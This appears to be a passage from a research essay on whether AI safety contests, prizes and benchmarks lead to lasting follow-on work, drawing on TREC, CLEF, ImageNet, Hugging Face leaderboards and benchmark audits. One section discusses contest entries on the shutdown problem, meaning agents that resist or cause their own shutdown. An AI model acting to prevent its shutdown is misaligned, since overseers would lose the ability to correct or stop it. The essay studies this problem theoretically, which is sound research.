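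We would expect something like this from the worked example. Mallen and colleagues made their models by adjusting a small part of existing ones, which costs far less than training TrojAI's classifiers from scratch. A group with a new idea about hidden knowledge can therefore usually afford to build a test for it.

It is harder to tell how much of this work resulted from the contest. ARC had published its report before it offered any prizes, and Mallen and colleagues present their work as an extension of the report. Christiano and Xu also kept working on the problem full time, as we would expect if persistent organisers keep research going. The prize may have had a different purpose. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a forum post written while the contest was open, says that it existed mostly to find people ARC might hire. ARC itself said that a major aim was to support people who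 wanted to understand the problem.

### The Alignment Awards and the shutdown problem

The AI Alignment Awards launched two contests in late 2022. One was about goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The other was about the shutdown problem, how to design an agent that shuts down when told to and doesn't try to cause or prevent the instruction. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* described people with no experience of alignment research as the "main target audience" and asked for about 500 words. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $75,000 over a year and a half.

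Akash (2023), in *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, reported 118 submissions and seven final prizes, which add up to $61,000. One winning paper was in effect an artifact, since Ethan Perez and three co-authors had used language models to write 154 datasets for testing other language models. Perez was an adviser to the contest, so the money went to the other three. People who use those datasets have no reason to mention the prize.

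Maximilian Snyder's entry left a test of another kind. He proved that no agent can always satisfy two reasonable-looking conditions without going round in circles. The first is that if two actions make shutdown equally likely, the agent should prefer the one with the higher expected score. The second is that if one action scores better than another both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, the agent should prefer it. Invented numbers show how they clash:

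| Action | Chance of shutdown | Score if shut down | Score if not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

The first condition makes the agent prefer A to B and C to D. The second makes it prefer B to C and D to A, because 1 is better than 0 and 11 is better than 10. The agent's preferences therefore form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. Anyone with a proposed solution can now check which of the two conditions it gives up, and Nate Soares, one of the judges, expected the result to be useful for this. The result needs no server or upkeep, but someone has to apply it by hand.

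The largest prize, $16,000, went to Elliott Thornley. He proved two theorems showing that the shutdown problem is hard even for agents that meet fairly weak conditions, then looked for the condition that would be safest to break. He chose the requirement that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. His proposed agent has no preference between being shut down sooner and later, and slightly improving one of those options doesn't give it a preference. It could learn this by facing the same situation repeatedly and earning more reward the more evenly it varied its choices.

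Thornley wrote in his entry that he intended to keep investigating, and a training method tends to lead to experiments. Any later papers of his on these agents would be follow-on work that did not rely on an artifact. They might not be a result of the contest, though, because an entry that already had two theorems and a training plan may well have come from a project he would have pursued anyway. Drafts dated before the contest was announced would help settle this, as would his own account of why he wrote the entry.

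There is firmer evidence that researchers were working on the question without the contest. Ryan Carey, who had won a second prize in the last round of the AI Alignment Prize for a post on the same family of problems, commented under a copy of Akash's results post to recommend his own new paper. The paper, which he was about to present at a conference, argues that the property researchers usually aim for isn't quite what a safety guarantee needs, and proposes a replacement called shutdown instructability. Interest in the question had lasted four and a half years by then, with no dataset and little sign that either contest was responsible. One experienced researcher had also replied to the contest announcement with a list of mathematical papers on the subject, several of them years old.

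### Missing tests or unformed questions

Where follow-on work from these contests looks thin, one possible reason is the lack of an artifact. Another is that the questions weren't yet clear enough for anyone to build one. The Alignment Awards organisers thought this was true of their own topics. When critics objected to subjective judging, the organisers answered that neither problem had been "sufficiently well-operationalized" for precise grading, and they were offering money to people who could define the problems better. Sam Bowman, who was helping with the Inverse Scaling Prize, said that its partly measurable criteria had eased the same worry there. That contest could score entries because there was already a way to measure whether a larger model does worse.

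The researcher who listed the older papers thought the technical side of the shutdown problem was mostly solved and that companies now had to be persuaded to use the solutions. But the organisers thought only a handful of people had seriously attempted the problem. People who disagree about whether a problem is open are unlikely to agree on a benchmark for it, and half the field might have thought a benchmark released in 2022 measured the wrong thing.

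Latent knowledge comes closest to separating the two explanations, because people began working on it before they built a test for it. The question was stated precisely from the beginning, with a list of ways an answer could fail. The AI Alignment Prize accepted any new idea about alignment, so it had no question on which follow-on work could be counted. This suggests that a clear question matters more than an artifact, at least for getting work started. But this is one case, and ARC's question also had the most prize money of the four contests and two researchers committed to it, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered most.

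Contests may also lead to more follow-on work than citations show. Even a count of all the papers on a contest's question would miss a funder who changes a grant after reading an essay. When ideas do reach papers, citations can give an unclear record of where they came from. *Split Personality Training* (2026) credits both ARC's report and the quirky models, but it presents the 2022 experiments as the motivation for the report, which came out a year before them. It doesn't mention the prize.

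It is easier to ask judges about this kind of influence than to count it. The organisers of the Worldviews Contest had set out in advance how an essay might help a judge, for instance by shifting an estimate or clarifying a concept. They could therefore have asked each judge afterwards which entries had done so and published the answers, as one reader requested. Schukraft's remark that the entries hadn't moved views very much is some evidence, but it is one staff member's summary, made in a comment on the day he posted the results.

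## Counts of papers and citations across science

Too few safety contests have run, and they differ too much, for their histories alone to show whether artifacts, money or people kept work going. Elsewhere in science, researchers have counted papers and citations on a much larger scale. Some counts cover thousands of topics, and others cover long-running contests of the kind DARPA and NIST pioneered.

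### Topics that won a prize

Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, compared topics linked to a scientific prize with similar topics that were not. They studied 405 prizes, including the Wolf Prize and the Turing Award, that were awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each prize to the topics on which its winner had published at least ten papers, and found matches for 11,539 of these topics in 19 disciplines.

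The comparisons came from a database of more than 172 million publications. For each prize topic, the researchers chose as many as 40 topics from the same discipline that had a similar history but no prize, then kept the five best matches. They compared six yearly measures: papers, citations, citations of the topic's leading scientists, and the numbers of scientists who continued to publish on the topic, scientists who published on it for the first time, and highly cited scientists from across the discipline. As a group, the prize topics had to be statistically indistinguishable from their matches on all six measures in each of the 11 years up to the prize. Fast-growing topics were therefore compared with topics growing just as fast.

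For each year after the prize, the researchers calculated

Δ = ln(Y) − ln(Ỹ)

where Y is the figure for the prize topic and Ỹ is the average for its five matches. A Δ of zero means no difference. They averaged Δ over all the prize topics and turned it back into a percentage with e^Δ − 1. Ten years after the prize, the average Δ for papers was 0.335, which makes 39.8 per cent.

| Measure, ten years after the prize | Prize topics compared with their matches |
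|---|---|
| Papers a year | +40% |
| Citations a year | +33% |
| Citations of the topic's leading scientists | +25% |
| Scientists who continue to publish on the topic | +55% |
| Scientists new to the topic | +37% |
| Highly cited scientists from the whole discipline | +47% |

The gap opened in the year after the prize and kept widening. Just under half of the newcomers were publishing their first paper, so the growth didn't come only from established scientists switching topics.

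These are averages, and a single prize is a much weaker predictor of a topic's growth. Only 60 per cent of the prize topics outgrew the five topics matched to them, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance.

Jin and colleagues also checked whether grants explained the difference. They took the 2,853 prize topics funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, and matched them again. Before the prize, these topics had the same NIH funding as their matches or slightly less. Their funding stayed flat afterwards, yet they grew faster than their matches. This is the best evidence so far against the idea that continued funding generally explains growth, although it covers one funder in one part of science.

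Topics grew most when the prizewinner had started working on them only a few years before the prize. Growth was also greater for prizes specific to one discipline than for general ones, and slightly greater for prizes with money than for those without.

The researchers describe their results as statistical associations and don't claim that prizes cause growth. Even with 66 checks, matching on past figures can't rule out a selection effect, because committees may notice something the figures miss, such as a recent result that everyone in the field already knows will open up new work. There are also about four topics for every award, and topics linked to the same winner probably rise and fall together, so the sample has fewer independent observations than topics. Some of the gap may also come from researchers leaving other topics in the same discipline, which is where the matches came from.

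Even so, the study matters for the artifact explanation, because its prizes rewarded finished work and required no dataset or scoring rule. A topic can therefore grow after a prize without a shared artifact. If a scored contest released a dataset and its question drew 30 per cent more papers than similar questions ten years later, it would have done no better than the average prize in this study. Safety contests may find even that hard to reach, since the organisers of the AI Alignment Prize gave up partly because their prize carried so little prestige.

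### What researchers say they got from TREC

An evaluation campaign is a recurring round of shared tasks in which organisers supply data, score the entries and hold a meeting to compare results. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST has run since 1992, is a campaign for programs that search documents. Its main product is the test collection, which contains documents, queries and people's judgments of which documents answer each query. The first TREC collection had about 750,000 documents, compared with about 12,000 in the largest collection in common use before TREC.

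NIST hired RTI International, a research organisation, to estimate the value of TREC. For *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (2010), Rowe, Wood and colleagues surveyed researchers in the field and based their results on the 93 respondents in the United States. Of these, 91 had used the test collections and 70 had published papers with them. Respondents seem to have valued the collections more than the workshops. Among users of the collections, 85 per cent called them very important to their research, while 55 per cent of those who had been to a TREC workshop said the same of the workshops.

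Nearly half of the respondents had also used the collections for tasks that TREC never set, such as measuring how fast documents download. A count of papers using the collections would include that work.

From the survey answers, Rowe and colleagues estimated that TREC brought researchers $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits for every dollar spent on it. The lower figure counts only the organisations that replied, and the higher one extends their answers to others. Both figures depend on respondents' guesses about what their work would have cost without TREC. The survey has no comparison group, and almost everyone who answered was a user, so it can't show how many researchers ignored TREC or tried it once and left.

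The respondents credited TREC with about a third of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, praised TREC but told the researchers that it had mattered less for web search since the early 2000s, because its collections had not grown to the sizes that search companies used. An artifact such as a test collection can lose its value when the problem grows beyond what it covers, even if its host still pays to maintain it.

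TREC's host kept paying for it, and running it cost about $29 million between 1991 and 2009, in 2009 prices, or roughly $1.5 million a year. The collections and the funding lasted equally long, so their effects can't be separated by looking at TREC as a whole. Its individual tasks, called tracks, are more useful because they started and stopped at different times.

| Track | Years | Organisations in first year | Highest | Organisations in last year |
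|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc (new queries on fixed documents) | 1992–99 | 18 | 42 | 41 |
| Routing (fixed queries on incoming documents) | 1992–97 | 16 | 25 | 21 |
| Filtering | 1995–2002 | 4 | 21 | 21 |
| Cross-language search | 1997–2002 | 13 | 16 | 9 |
| Speech | 1997–2000 | 13 | 13 | 3 |
| Spanish | 1994–96 | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Chinese | 1996–97 | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| Natural-language processing | 1996–97 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

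TREC's organisers closed the ad hoc track when it had 41 participants, close to its peak, so lack of interest can't have been the reason. By contrast, the speech track had dwindled to three. Besides the two original tracks, TREC opened ten more between 1994 and 1997, and six of those closed within three years. All of them had the same host, annual meeting and kind of data, which suggests that these don't guarantee a following.

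TREC kept using the ad hoc track's documents after that track closed. Its question-answering track, which required programs to return an answer instead of a list of documents, used the same disks until 2001. TREC was still choosing the tasks, so this shows reuse only within a funded programme.

### Who gets the citations

CLEF, a European campaign for multilingual and image search, began as part of TREC and became independent in 2000. *The Scholarly Impact of CLEF (2000–2009)* (Tsikrika, Larsen and colleagues, 2013) counted citations to the 873 papers in CLEF's first ten years of proceedings. It found 9,137 citations in Google Scholar and 905 in Scopus, a commercial database that covers fewer conferences and did not include the papers from 2000 and 2001.

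The citations did not go mainly to people who had entered the tasks:

| Type of paper | Share of papers | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' papers, on their own methods | 86% | 64% |
| Organisers' overviews, on the task, data and results | 11% | 30% |
| Papers about evaluation in general | 3% | 6% |

These shares imply that an overview received about 28 citations on average and a participant's paper about 8. Seven of the ten most cited papers were overviews, and overviews received 55 per cent of the citations to the 2009 proceedings. Researchers who use a task's data normally cite its overview, so we would expect this pattern if the artifact was CLEF's most valuable product. But some of the citations may be passing mentions, and Tsikrika and colleagues did not read the citing papers to check.

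The most-cited quarter of the papers received 72 per cent of the citations, and the least-cited quarter received 1.5 per cent. CLEF ran 14 groups of tasks, which it calls labs, and three of them accounted for 72 per cent of the citations. The 62 papers from the image lab's task on retrieving medical pictures received 1,002 citations. INFILE, a lab that ran for two years, produced eight papers with five citations in total.

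TRECVid, which tests programs that search and analyse video, separated from TREC in 2003. In *The Scholarly Impact of TRECVid (2003-2009)*, Thornley, Johnson and colleagues searched Google Scholar for every paper that used TRECVid's data or scoring, or described a method tried there, and removed papers that only mentioned TRECVid. They found 2,073 papers with 15,828 citations. Of these papers, 310 came from TRECVid's own workshop, so about 85 per cent appeared elsewhere. The count of 873 CLEF papers probably leaves out a similar body of work, because it covers only the proceedings.

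| What was counted | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEF proceedings, 2000–2009 | 873 | 9,137 | 10.5 |
| The image lab's papers in those proceedings, 2003–2009 | 179 | 1,937 | 10.8 |
| All papers derived from TRECVid, 2003–2009 | 2,073 | 15,828 | 7.6 |
| TRECVid workshop papers on a shorter list, 2003–2009 | 205 | 2,285 | 11.1 |

The last row is the fairest comparison with CLEF's image lab. Tsikrika and colleagues compiled it from the workshop papers in the TRECVid data and concluded that the two campaigns had about the same impact. The TRECVid citations come from an earlier search, so they had less time to build up.

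Organisers ask everyone to cite one particular TRECVid paper, which had more than 400 citations, about a tenth of the total for 2006. Three teams that scored near the top in 2006 averaged 18 citations for each of their 2007 papers, while three middling teams averaged 6. The top teams also published 55 papers in 2007 and the others 8, so the top teams were probably larger or better funded to begin with, and citation counts partly reflect that.

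Thornley and colleagues define the papers they study as ones that could not have been written without TRECVid. They also say that researchers could have developed new video methods without it but would have struggled to compare them. Both claims can be true, because TRECVid may have changed how researchers tested their ideas without changing how many researchers had them. Thornley and colleagues acknowledge that only a control in which TRECVid never happened would show what difference it made.

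### After a task's best years

Citations to CLEF's labs often peaked with the papers from their second or third year and then fell, similar to the decline in the worked example. Two exceptions also fit that example. A task on labelling photographs attracted more interest in its fourth year, when organisers gave it a new collection and new ways of scoring. A lab on searching speech recovered in 2005, when it switched from broadcast news to conversation. The organisers had done more work in both cases, so these revivals are also evidence that persistent organisers matter.

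Older papers continued to gain citations. In 2013, Tsikrika and colleagues repeated an earlier study's 2011 count of citations to the image lab's papers. The total in Google Scholar had risen by 23 per cent, from 1,573 to 1,937. Citations to the 20 papers from 2004 rose from 210 to 340, seven to nine years after publication. Some of the added citations may come from older papers that Google Scholar had only just indexed, and the count doesn't separate these from citations in new papers.

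TRECVid ran a task on shot boundary detection from 2003 to 2007 and ended it when progress seemed to have levelled off. The task was to find the point where one camera shot gives way to the next. "Shot" and "boundary" were among the most common words in the titles of TRECVid papers in 2003, but neither was in 2004, although the task had three more years to run. Researchers had evidently moved on before the organisers closed the task, so the closure probably didn't cause the decline. "Rushes", meaning raw footage, was a common title word in 2008, the last year of a task on summarising such footage, but no longer was by 2009. In that case the work may have stopped because the task did, as we would expect if researchers were following the organisers' programme.

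These word counts cover only papers derived from TRECVid, so they leave out researchers who kept working on shot boundaries with other data.

### How much use an ordinary artifact gets

TREC, CLEF and TRECVid are unusually successful cases, since they lasted long enough for somebody to study them. *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks* (Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues, 2021) counts 67 shared tasks at just three language-processing conferences in 2020, and cites an estimate of more than 100 in the field between 2014 and 2016. Few of these can have had a following like TREC's.

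The same people tend to enter shared tasks repeatedly. Of the 138 respondents to Parra Escartín and colleagues' survey who had taken part in one, 80 per cent had done so at least twice and 34 per cent at least five times. The survey spread through mailing lists and social media, so it probably reached enthusiasts more than others. It still suggests that adding up the entrants to successive contests will overstate how many researchers they attract. Some who gave up mentioned a high barrier to entry, or earlier results they could not reproduce.

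Two studies of machine learning give a better idea of what happens to most datasets and benchmarks. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) used records from Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to the datasets they used. Between 2015 and 2020, researchers working on the same task concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets. More than half of all recorded uses were of datasets from only twelve institutions. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covered 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. Many never came into wide use, and a large share quickly approached saturation, the point at which the best methods score so high that a benchmark no longer distinguishes between them.

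Both studies rely on records of published results, so they miss people who used a dataset without reporting a score that anyone collected. They also don't compare questions that had a benchmark with questions that had none. They do provide a base rate for how much use to expect of an artifact when nothing else is known about it. A dataset released by a contest will probably see little use, particularly if the organisers don't belong to one of the institutions whose datasets are already widely used. The concentration of use on those institutions' datasets may also narrow what a field works on.

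Against this base rate, Cybench's adoption by two governments and Anthropic looks more impressive, and the silence around some other SafeBench winners looks normal.

### What could be counted for safety contests

A study like Jin and colleagues' could in principle cover safety contests. For each contest, researchers would collect all the papers on its question from several years before and after, whether or not they used an artifact. They would compare the growth in papers with the growth for five questions of similar size and history that never had a contest. A record of later grants would help test the funding explanation.

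Matching would be difficult for a question that the Alignment Research Center had only just set out in a report, because it has no ten-year history to match. Most of the contests ended in 2022 or later, so only a few years of later papers exist, whereas the prize study followed its topics for ten years. The choice of database would also matter. CLEF had a tenth as many citations in Scopus as in Google Scholar, and Scopus would presumably cover safety research even less well, since much of it appears first on forums.

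The sample would be tiny, with only nine contests. Five of the efforts described earlier offered money and left an artifact: TrojAI, the Trojan Detection Challenge, the Inverse Scaling Prize, BASALT and SafeBench. Four were essay or proposal contests: the AI Alignment Prize, the Worldviews Contest, the prizes for eliciting latent knowledge and the Alignment Awards. If contests had no effect and each question had an even chance of outgrowing its matches, seven or more of the nine would do so about 9 per cent of the time. Eight or more would do so only 2 per cent of the time, so eight is a reasonable threshold for ruling out luck.

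Now suppose that contests work as well as scientific prizes seem to, and 60 per cent of the questions outgrow their matches. The chance of reaching eight out of nine is then

9 × 0.6⁸ × 0.4 + 0.6⁹ ≈ 0.07

A study of these nine contests would therefore miss a real effect of that size about 13 times out of 14. Researchers would need roughly 200 contests to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Comparing the two kinds of contest is harder still, because there are only nine contests. If all five questions with artifacts outgrew their matches and none of the other four did, luck would be a poor explanation, since only one of the 126 ways to distribute five successes among nine contests gives that result. With one exception on each side, luck would produce a split at least that lopsided one time in six. Counting each round or edition separately would increase the number of cases but add little evidence,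 because the rounds shared organisers, topics and many entrants.

Individual artifacts offer a larger sample. TrojAI, the Inverse Scaling Prize and SafeBench produced 46 datasets and benchmarks in total. Researchers could record what each cost to build and how many outside papers used it, to test whether expensive artifacts attract more work than cheap ones, as the worked example predicts. This comparison would exclude essay contests. Most of SafeBench's losing entries should also be public, so researchers could compare the eight winners with the benchmarks that came closest to winning. Because both groups are artifacts, that comparison would measure what the prize itself added.

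## What happens when a leaderboard closes, stalls or is solved

If maintaining a leaderboard keeps people working on a question, work should slow when maintenance stops. Closures provide a rough test, because a well-known leaderboard sometimes loses its organisers, website or computing power while its data stay online. But operators choose when to close, often when interest is already falling, so a decline after a closure may have other causes. Continued work after a closure is therefore stronger evidence than a decline.

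### ImageNet

The ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in recognising what photographs show, ran from 2010 to 2017. In its best-known task, a program made five guesses at the object in each photo, choosing from 1,000 categories, and got the photo wrong if all five missed. Park, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*, give the number of entries to the challenge and the lowest error rate on this task for each year:

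| Year | Entries | Lowest error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 35 | 28% |
| 2011 | 15 | 26% |
| 2012 | 29 | 16% |
| 2013 | 81 | 12% |
| 2014 | 123 | 7% |
| 2015 | 157 | 3.6% |
| 2016 | 172 | 3.0% |
| 2017 | 115 | 2.3% |

Entries to the ImageNet contest fell by a third in its last year. By then the winner missed only about 2,250 of the 100,000 hidden test photos, which left little room to improve, and entrants may have known that the contest was ending. ImageNet (2017) announced that its July workshop would mark the end of the competitions and focus on unanswered questions, and on the day of the workshop it handed all three of its challenges to Kaggle.

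The yearly deadline, the workshop and the supply of new test material all stopped. As late as 2017, the organisers had added 5,500 test images to the task of finding objects in photos, and new clips to a similar task on video. The data stayed available, and ImageNet lists a server that scores results on the hidden photos, with a limit of two submissions a week. ImageNet's maintainers updated the test set in October 2019, so a little upkeep continued for at least two years.

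Researchers kept using ImageNet's photos after the challenge ended. RobustBench, which opened three years after the last challenge, has a ranking for ImageNet as well as for CIFAR-10. ImageNet describes classification as its most popular task, even though the data for it had not changed since 2012, so fresh data can't have been the main attraction. Some past winners had already taken their methods elsewhere. Their recent work, shown in a poster session at the last workshop, included a study of brain scans, a paper on imitation learning and software for running neural networks on phones.

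This example best supports the view that data alone can sustain work, but it is extreme, since few datasets were as famous.

### Papers with Code

The studies of dataset use and benchmark saturation relied on records from Papers with Code, a website that gathered scores from published papers and ranked them, but ran no tests of its own. Robert Stojnic, one of the site's creators, counted more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards, according to Coursera. Meta, which owned the site, shut it down around 24 July 2025. Users found out when its address began redirecting to GitHub.

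According to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code · Shutdown record*, the losses included the live rankings and the API, but an archive remains. CodeSOTA offers itself as the replacement, so it has an interest in making the loss look serious. The papers, datasets and code were on other sites and were unaffected.

Several people set out to rebuild the rankings. Niels works on the open-source team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. He used AI agents to read papers and generate leaderboards, but he was checking the results himself and had covered only some prominent papers. Hugging Face also added a page of trending papers with links to their code.

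Nobody seems to have shown that the closure slowed research on any topic, and this would be hard to show so soon in such a fast-growing field. Researchers who already know which benchmark to use don't need an index of benchmarks, though newcomers might. The closure more clearly damaged record-keeping. For example, TrojAI had ended only about seven months earlier, so most unpaid use of its data after the programme would be missing from these records.

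### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face opened its Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023, after one of its teams had tried to reproduce the published scores of several language models and found it nearly impossible. Anyone could submit an open (publicly downloadable) model, and Hugging Face tested every model on the same questions in the same order, using spare capacity on its own computers. Hugging Face paid for all the scoring, whereas RobustBench's entrants run it themselves.

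Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gives three reasons for replacing the leaderboard's tests after a year and about 7,400 models. Models had reached the human baseline on several tests, some newer models showed signs of having trained on the questions, and some tests contained errors. The new version opened in June 2024 with six harder benchmarks. The team spent a couple of weeks checking by hand how the software ran and scored them. It also let users vote on which models to score first, because spare computing power was limited.

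Upkeep of the leaderboard continued after that. In *Are no models being evaluated due to the lighteval/MATH-Hard dataset being unavailable?*, T145 asked why a new 685-billion-parameter model hadn't appeared, and a maintainer replied that the computing cluster was full. In February 2025 Hugging Face rescored 3,751 submissions because its software had rejected correct math answers over their formatting. The correction raised the average score on the math test by 4.66 points and moved some models more than 200 places in the overall ranking, according to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*.

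The leaderboard closed a month later. In a post on Hugging Face's site, burtenshaw called it "completed, retired, dead". *OpenEvals*, the page of Hugging Face's evaluation team, lists it as an archived project with more than 11,000 models evaluated and gives no reason for the closure. Lack of interest is unlikely to be the reason. The second version scored about 470 models a month up to February 2025, compared with about 620 for the first, but the full cluster was limiting the number.

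The results are still public. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive*, which covers the first version, holds 7,059 datasets. The benchmarks also remained available, so people with enough hardware could still test their own models, but they no longer had a neutral party to do it for free.

burtenshaw recommended several leaderboards run by other groups, including Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers and vote, and argued that sharing the load was more sustainable than relying on one company. One user replied angrily that the alternatives covered only the big providers' models, which left independent developers nowhere to compare their own. This is a single complaint, but it identifies the group that free scoring had helped most, as the worked example would predict.

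Hugging Face later tried a cheaper arrangement. In February 2026 it introduced Community Evals, which lets each benchmark's dataset page host its own leaderboard and collect scores from model pages (InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking*, 2026). Other users can submit scores too, and a badge marks those that someone can reproduce (Hugging Face's *Community Evals*, 2026). Anyone can download the rankings (Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data*). In a comment on *Community Evals*, a developer of the planning benchmark ACPBench welcomed the change because many good benchmarks fade when their makers lack the resources to maintain a leaderboard. Free hosting should help, but somebody still has to run the models and repair the tests.

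### Benchmarks that wore out in 2026

A test can also fail while its host is still active. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems from 12 public Python projects. A model writes a fix for each problem, and hidden automatic tests check whether it works. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after experts had checked it, and most leading developers reported scores on it. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting its own scores and advised others to do the same.

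OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent), most often tests that required a detail the instructions never mentioned. If nobody could pass those 82 honestly, the highest honest score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6 per cent, compared with the best reported score of 80.9 per cent.

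OpenAI also found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their published solutions, which had evidently been in their training data. Its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points on the 500-task test, slightly more than the 6 points the best score had gained in the previous half year. The finding is more believable because OpenAI built the benchmark itself. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

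OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. On that estimate, at most 70 per cent were sound, so at least 10 points of the top score must have come from broken tasks. Some tasks had tests so incomplete that a partial fix could pass.

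FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, lasted about 14 months. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best score rose from about 5 per cent at the launch in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026, when Epoch declared the tier saturated. Epoch had published a corrected version with 43 of the original 50 problems only three months earlier, so the corrected test was useful for only about three months.

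### What a short life costs a funder

OpenAI's audits help show what upkeep involves. To build SWE-bench Verified, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, for a total of 5,097 reviews. The later audit took at least 828 reviews, and the check of SWE-bench Pro took 1,430. If a review takes an hour and an engineer costs $100 an hour (both figures are invented), the three jobs would cost about $510,000, $83,000 and $143,000. Automatic screening made the last one cheaper by clearing 445 of the 731 tasks, which the engineers could then skip, though any faults it missed are still there.

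For a safety funder, the cost of replacing tests may matter more than the cost of checking them. SafeBench paid $250,000 for eight benchmarks, an average of about $31,000 each. If each replacement cost the same, a funder who wanted a working test for all eight questions over five years would pay about $31,000 every time a test had to be replaced.

| How long a benchmark lasts | Replacements needed in five years | Cost of the replacements |
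|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | $500,000 |
| 18 months | 3 | $750,000 |
| 1 year | 4 | $1,000,000 |

The funder would need to reserve two to four times the original prize money, plus pay for anyone who checks entries. Even two to four times is probably too low, given what the larger benchmarks must have cost to build. But the short-lived tests above were ones that the richest AI companies were competing to pass. A safety benchmark with few users may last longer because fewer people are trying to beat it. RobustBench seems to have stalled after four years with its top scores still well below the maximum. A funder could start by reserving enough for one replacement, and spend it only if scores approach the maximum and outsiders are still using the test.

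### Wear from repeated submission

A held-out test set can become less reliable even if nobody sees the answers. Entrants learn a little about the hidden data from each score, and someone who submits often enough can tune a program to that data without making it any better at the task. Researchers call this adaptive overfitting.

ImageNet (2015) describes how a team at Baidu, the Chinese search company, used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times to the test server between November 2014 and May 2015. The limit of two submissions a week would have allowed fewer than 50. The organisers explained that extra submissions let a team pick the luckiest of many similar programs and use the test data to guide its next experiments. They told the team that its results weren't directly comparable with other people's and asked it to stay away for 12 months. The team apologised for what it called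 a mistake.

A small calculation shows how much luck alone can add. Suppose a program would get a share p of all possible questions right, and the test has n questions. Chance then spreads its score around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). If someone submits k equally good programs whose mistakes are independent, the best score will be, on average,

p + z × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where z is about 1.5 for 10 tries, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. With p at 50 per cent, luck adds the following number of points:

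| Tries | Test of 40 questions | Test of 1,000 questions | Test of 100,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 20 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 26 | 5.1 | 0.5 |

How much repeated tries can inflate a score depends far more on the size of the test than on the number of tries. A benchmark as small as Cybench, which has 40 puzzles, gives very little protection. ImageNet's 100,000 hidden photos give a lot, but close rankings can still be unreliable. If every program had a true error rate of 5 per cent, the best of 200 independent tries would look about 0.2 points better than it really was, and only 0.23 points separated first and second place in 2017. One team's submissions usually make many of the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

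An entrant can score higher by combining lucky submissions than by picking the luckiest one. Suppose someone submits 100 sheets of random answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. About half will score above 50 per cent. If the entrant keeps those and answers each question by majority vote among them, the combined sheet will score about 57 per cent, compared with about 54 per cent for the best single sheet.

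In *The Ladder* (2015), Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a simple defence. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by more than a fixed step. Otherwise it shows the previous best again, so the entrant can't pick out the slightly lucky sheets to combine by voting. In the example, with a displayed score of 50 per cent and a step of 5 points, the chance that any of the 100 random sheets clears the step is about 8 per cent. But a real improvement of 3 points would also go unreported. On a test of 100,000 questions, a step of half a point would give the same protection, so the rule hides only smaller improvements on large tests, where it is least needed.

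Blum and Hardt also proved that, with a suitable step, the gap between the reported best score and the true one grows at most in proportion to

(ln(kn) / n)^(1/3)

With the rule, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 on a 1,000-question test raises the error bound by only about 12 per cent. Without it, the gain from the voting trick grows roughly with √k, where k is the number of submissions, until the score nears the ceiling, so a hundred times as many submissions could produce up to ten times the error.

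### How much of this happens in practice

Two large studies found much less damage than the theory allows. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues examined more than 100 Kaggle competitions that, like HiggsML, had a public ranking and a final one on hidden data. If entrants had tuned their programs to the public data, their scores should have dropped on the final data, but the study found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Individual cases do occur, such as the HiggsML entrant who lost first place.

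Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test photos by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. Programs from almost a decade of research scored 11 to 14 points lower on them. The programs that did better on the old photos still generally did better on the new ones, and their lead had grown. Overfitting from years of tuning to the old test would have shrunk that lead, because the newest programs would have gained the most from the tuning. Recht and colleagues concluded that scores fell because the new photos were slightly harder.

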